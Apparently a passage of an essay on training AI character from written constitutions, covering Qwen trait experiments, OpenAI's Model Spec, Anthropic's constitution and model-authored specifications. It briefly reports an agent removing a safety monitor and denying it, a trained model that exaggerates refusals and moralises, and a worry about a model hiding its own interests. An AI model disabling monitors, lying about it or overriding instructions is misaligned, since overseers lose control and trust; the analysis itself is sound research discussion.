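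Two of the statements also conflict. Under one, the model should reject middle views, and under the next, it should see things from many perspectives. The same conflict appeared in the trained model's answer when the researcher asked about the Trump administration. The model condemned the harm the administration had done, called for honest listening to its supporters, then returned to a warning about power.

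Only the prompt for the chosen answers also included an instruction to repeat the traits and reason about them before answering. This goes against Yang and colleagues' advice to keep the two prompts as alike as possible. Some of what the model learned may come from the extra reasoning instead of the constitution.

The trained model also tended to exaggerate. In one test, it believed that its developers would use its conversations to train it to comply with every request. It refused every harmful request and explained its good intentions, unasked, in every private note. In one note, it called a request for help cheating on a test "a moment of extreme moral gravity". The ideal formula for preference training predicts this exaggeration, because a small β multiplies every difference between the two prompts. The experiment shows how strongly a model can change by learning from its own prompted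 answers, but it did not measure whether the answers got better.

A reader of the post objected to another of the fifteen statements, "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests." The sentence implies that the model has interests that conflict with humanity's. The reader worried that training on it could produce a model that seems to be suppressing its real wishes and might act on them in unfamiliar situations. This is a guess, but the concern applies to pointing in general. A model fills in whatever the sentence leaves out, possibly with an assumption that the author never noticed making.

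### Traits that move together

*Side Effects of Character Training* measured how training on one constitution affects the qualities described in others. It used the eleven Qwen models that Maiya and colleagues had released. These models answered moral dilemmas, and other models judged which of two answers better fitted a constitution, without being told which model had written each. The results are Elo scores, the kind used to rate chess players, where a gain of 400 points means the underlying score is ten times higher.

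Models trained on a constitution gained an average of 156 points on it, which multiplies the underlying score by about 2.5. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness (another name for the flourishing constitution). Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score. Before this training, the model had already learned to be helpful and harmless, so training could do little to raise its goodness score and could easily lower it.

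The most worrying side effect was that training a model to be sarcastic raised its score on the harmful constitution more than training it to be harmful did. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the untrained model, and the harmful model scored 115 points above it. A designer who wanted only a witty assistant would have had no reason to expect this from the wording of the specification.

When the researchers instead put the sarcastic constitution in the untrained model's prompt, the link to harmful behaviour disappeared. The judges saw the prompted model's sarcasm as an obvious performance. Prompting with the harmful constitution raised the goodness score, because the model refused to follow it. Training on the mathematical constitution raised the mathematical score by 223 points, but using it as a prompt lowered that score by 26.

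The same text can therefore produce different behaviour depending on whether it is in the prompt or has shaped the training. This complicates any comparison with the prompted model, since testing the prompt would have missed the problem with sarcasm. However, GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen answers, so the harmful behaviour could come from its version of sarcasm. Repeating the training with Qwen's own prompted answers would settle whether it does. The scores also come from a single base model and a set of moral dilemmas, which aren't the best test of a mathematical or poetic character.

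A loving prompt removed most of the harmful behaviour from the model trained to be harmful, while harmful prompts had little effect on the model trained to be loving. This difference is reassuring, but it may depend on the harmless habits Qwen had learned before this training.

### Reasons and judgement in published specifications

AI companies now rely heavily on their models to interpret what they write. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its specification, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style so that style can adapt to what people prefer.

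OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The Spec itself warns that a model that only follows instructions literally will fail people "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this warning and another, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

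In the Spec's example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user might regret sending it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wants its models to take the same approach to the company's own instructions, including those in the Spec. A model may therefore say that the text has led to a bad result, but it shouldn't quietly replace the text with its own judgement. This limits how far a model's actions may go beyond its specification, even if it can see problems the authors missed.

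Mowshowitz finds that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't help with difficult cases. Information theory supports this criticism. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 99%, an example that confirms it supplies about 0.01 bits of information, compared with a full bit if the model is split evenly between two answers. Examples are most useful where the model would otherwise be unsure or confidently wrong.

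Mowshowitz also objects to the removal of sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI counted these as guidance on style, but in the 2023 experiment, a constitution consisting only of sentences about loving humanity and serving its good changed much more than style. The five values can also conflict. For instance, telling someone an unwelcome truth can be honest and still cause harm. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs.

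Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude models in January 2026. The company writes that rules can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations", and that it doesn't intend the document to be a rigid legal text. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes the company's hope that models will "exercise good judgment across a wide range of novel situations". To make that possible, Anthropic explains the reasons for what it wants.

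Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude, having learned from so much human text, to reason with human concepts. Using these words is pointing, in the sense described earlier. Anthropic keeps firm rules for a few extreme cases. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that these include a ban on helping with biological weapons, and that the company uses the document to generate training data and rank answers.

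A reason helps a model extend a rule to new cases, but if the reason is bad, the model will extend the rule badly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* includes a constitution that derives honesty and three other rules from being pro-America. A model that took this reason seriously might lie whenever it thought a lie would serve the country. A rule to be honest with no reason attached wouldn't justify those lies, but it also wouldn't help the model decide whether a surprise party counts as a lie.

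Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says that its specification fully determines how its models behave. Anthropic writes that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the Spec was updated, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

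### Reading the outputs and revising the prompt

Designers usually revise a specification after writing it. Maiya and colleagues refined their constitutions after testing early models. They suggest that their trait measurements could help designers adjust individual words, for example to separate a loving character from a merely flattering one. OpenAI plans to revise the Spec in response to research, feedback and experience of how people use its models, and has asked the public which parts they disagree with.

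Each revision adds information that the first prompt did not contain. If a designer tries eight wordings and picks the one with the best outputs, the choice provides at most three bits of information about what the designer wants. People often recognise faults in an answer that they could not have listed in advance. A designer might write "be direct, even when the truth is hard to hear", then read a reply that tells a grieving widow she should have called the doctor sooner, and add a sentence about timing and kindness.

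The revised prompt can therefore be much better than anything the designer could have written at the start. Anyone comparing the final model with "the designer" should specify whether they mean the designer before or after reading the outputs. They should also count that reading as human supervision, even though nobody labelled any pairs.

Revising the prompt after reading a small sample of outputs has two weaknesses. Rare problems are easy to miss, and a designer who revises until the outputs look right will fix only the faults they can recognise. If they also prefer confident answers to accurate ones, every revision may make the model worse. Testing for qualities that the prompt doesn't mention helps with both problems, because it doesn't depend on the designer noticing faults while reading.

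### When a model helps to write the specification

Models now write parts of the specification too. Kundu and colleagues started from five traits and 44 questions. A 175-billion-parameter model then proposed more traits and wrote 97,706 questions about them and the original five. Since the choice of questions affected how well the reward model recognised harm, the model that wrote them partly determined what the chatbot learned about what is good for humanity. Maiya and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B expand their handwritten questions, and the second stage of their training let each model elaborate its own character.

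Models have also contributed to a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

The question of whether the trained model exceeds "the designer" is then ambiguous. If the designer is whoever wrote the words, a model can be one of its own designers, and exceeding them would partly mean improving on itself. It seems more useful to ask who could have rejected the words. Someone at Anthropic presumably approved each sentence of the constitution, whatever its origin, and can change it after seeing the results. That person's judgement still limits the process wherever they can tell a good sentence from a bad one.

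A person's approval of a specification means less when they can't evaluate it. If the model in training writes its own specification and a person accepts it unread, the text adds nothing to what the model already had, and the information bound from earlier is the same as with no prompt. A different model could contribute knowledge that the trained model lacks. An earlier version from the same family may share many of the trained model's errors, so it could write a mistaken assumption into the specification that the trained model would fail to correct.

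The designer can also be a large group. *C3AI* (2025) describes a project called Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them. The researchers then grouped the chosen guidelines, rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on them. Many voters must have disagreed with some of the principles. A model that followed the principles faithfully could do better than most of the voters by their own standards, because the vote might filter out their random mistakes, though not their shared ones. In conversations the voters hadn't imagined, the meaning of the principles would still depend on the model.
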